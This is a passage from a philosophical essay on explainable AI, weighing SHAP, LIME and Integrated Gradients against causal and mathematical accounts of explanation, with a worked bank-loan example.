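Some of Watson's criticism applies better to LIME than to SHAP. Watson treats both as linear approximations near the input, whose slopes can change with the size of the neighbourhood, but Shapley values are not fitted to a neighbourhood. Exact Shapley values also have no sampling error to report, but a user can still be wrong to infer an effect from a score, and that inference needs an error rate. Watson points out that testing such inferences ought to be easy for a model that is fixed, deterministic and open to queries, because a researcher can change its inputs at will and no hidden confounder can interfere.

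Watson also argues that the dispute over marginal and conditional scores disappears once people separate explaining the model from explaining the system it represents. On this view, marginal scores suit questions about the model, and conditional scores suit questions about the system. The claim about marginal scores agrees with their derivation from interventions. Conditional scores are not enough for questions about the system, since they made a large breakfast look protective against diabetes. Watson does ask for a causal model of the system as well, and most of the answer comes from that model.

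### Simplification as a virtue

A linear explanation of a network might be a useful idealisation. Critics sometimes dismiss such post-hoc explanations as rationalisations, because the simple formula shown to the user works differently from the network and sometimes gives different outputs. But scientists also explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law ignores the attraction between gas molecules, yet it helps to explain why heating a sealed tin raises the pressure inside. Leaving out the attraction makes the law easier to grasp and shows that the attraction hardly matters here.

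This defence works best for LIME, which is meant to approximate the model near one input and can report how good the approximation is. It is less convincing for Shapley scores because they come with no stated limits, whereas physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, such as at very high pressure. Setting the attraction between molecules to zero is also harmless because its effect is small, but a Shapley score can be zero because two large effects cancel. For the bank's rule, the additive formula is wrong by half the full range for two of the four kinds of applicant. The comparison with the gas law would be fairer if the bank published those errors with the scores.

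In a related argument about scientific research, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) claims that approximate explanations of a model can give justified understanding, provided that researchers state their limits and test them. Oh draws an analogy with experts, who often make reliable decisions but explain them inaccurately, and whose judgement we accept because of their record. In a medical example, attributions suggest hypotheses about biological mechanisms, which researchers then compare with other evidence.

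A doctor's good record is a reason to trust the diagnosis, but not their account of how they reached it. An attribution corresponds to that account, which weakens the analogy with experts. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) adds that a person who gives reasons shows a decision in a favourable light from their own point of view, which requires recognisable concerns and beliefs. Black-box models lack these, so the paper recommends treating the explanations as causal instead.

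Oh's proposal is stronger as an account of how to find hypotheses, since a hypothesis can be worth testing even if its source is unreliable. But Oh explicitly excludes methods that do no better than random attribution, and cites experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing when used to predict the effects of small changes. Oh's defence therefore doesn't cover these two methods when they are used for that purpose.

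Buijsman reaches a similar position in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*. Machine learning can contribute to causal explanations of the world when researchers build models specifically for causal inference. Structure extracted from an ordinary predictive model is only a starting point, because accurate predictions don't guarantee that the structure is correct. Even methods built for causal inference can be unreliable. Buijsman describes one that learns causal graphs with neural networks. In 100 runs, it found one true arrow 54 times, reversed that arrow 35 times, and included a false arrow 95 times.

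### Whether a computed function has causes

A mother cannot divide 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not a multiple of 3. This explains her failure without citing a cause. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that explanations of trained models are also mathematical. On this view, people want to understand a function, which is an abstract object that many different computers can run. Its output depends on its input the way a sum depends on the numbers added.

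Buijsman keeps most of Woodward's account. Someone can still replace one input, cut it off from whatever normally determines it, and work out what the function would return. But mathematical dependence seems to hold in both directions. Given a desired output, software can search for the nearest input that would produce it, yet we explain outputs by inputs and not the reverse. Buijsman answers that any run of the program must use the input before it produces the output.

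That answer gives the causal view some support, because the order of steps is a fact about machines that run the program. *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron 2023) applies Woodward's notion of causation directly to the model. Others describe the passage of an image through a network's layers as a causal process. As long as the computer works properly, both views imply the same output for a different input, so the choice between them doesn't affect an attribution's accuracy.

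The choice of account can matter when two programs compute the same function, as with Alice, whom a bank rejected for her gender without checking her credit. On the causal-process view, her gender alone caused the rejection, and the Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same result if the graph includes the credit check. On the mathematical view, the rule treats gender and credit alike, so equal scores are appropriate. Sundararajan and colleagues' implementation invariance requirement fits the mathematical view. A standard neural network processes all its inputs on every run, so this problem seldom affects its input scores. It does affect claims about the network's internal parts, where different components can produce the same output.

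### Causal grounding and sufficient explanation

Baron holds that someone understands why an output occurred only if they have a true belief about something that caused it. Partial causal understanding requires identifying at least one cause, and full causal understanding requires identifying all of them without mistakes. For the bank's rule, the Shapley scores and Integrated Gradients identify both causes, which is all Baron's definition of full causal understanding requires. But the earlier counterexamples show that we can't rely on these methods to do this in general.

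Baron also treats knowledge of causes as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. On Woodward's account, an explanation also needs a generalisation that connects causes to effects. A marginal Shapley value is causally grounded in the model because it averages the effects of actual changes to the inputs. Integrated Gradients is also causally grounded, because it averages slopes, which are rates of change under such interventions. This grounding does not make either number a sufficient explanation, because the averaging can remove the information that the person needs.

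In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward say that a car accelerated because Mary pressed the accelerator is a shallow explanation, but still an explanation. Someone who hears it can reasonably infer that the car would not have sped up if she had not pressed the pedal. The applicant cannot make the same kind of inference from the house's score of 1/2, since the bank would have approved the loan without the house.

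This gap remains even though the scores add up exactly to the difference in outputs. Running the bank's rule on the applicant and the baseline already shows that the outputs differ by 1, and scores of 1/2 and 1/2 add no further counterfactual claim unless the reader also knows how the features combine. The sum is still useful in practice, because if a bank shows only the features that make its decision look fair, the displayed scores won't add up to that difference, and the applicant can ask what is missing. An applicant who wants to know whether the house mattered only needs to be told that either the house or the guarantor alone would have secured the loan.
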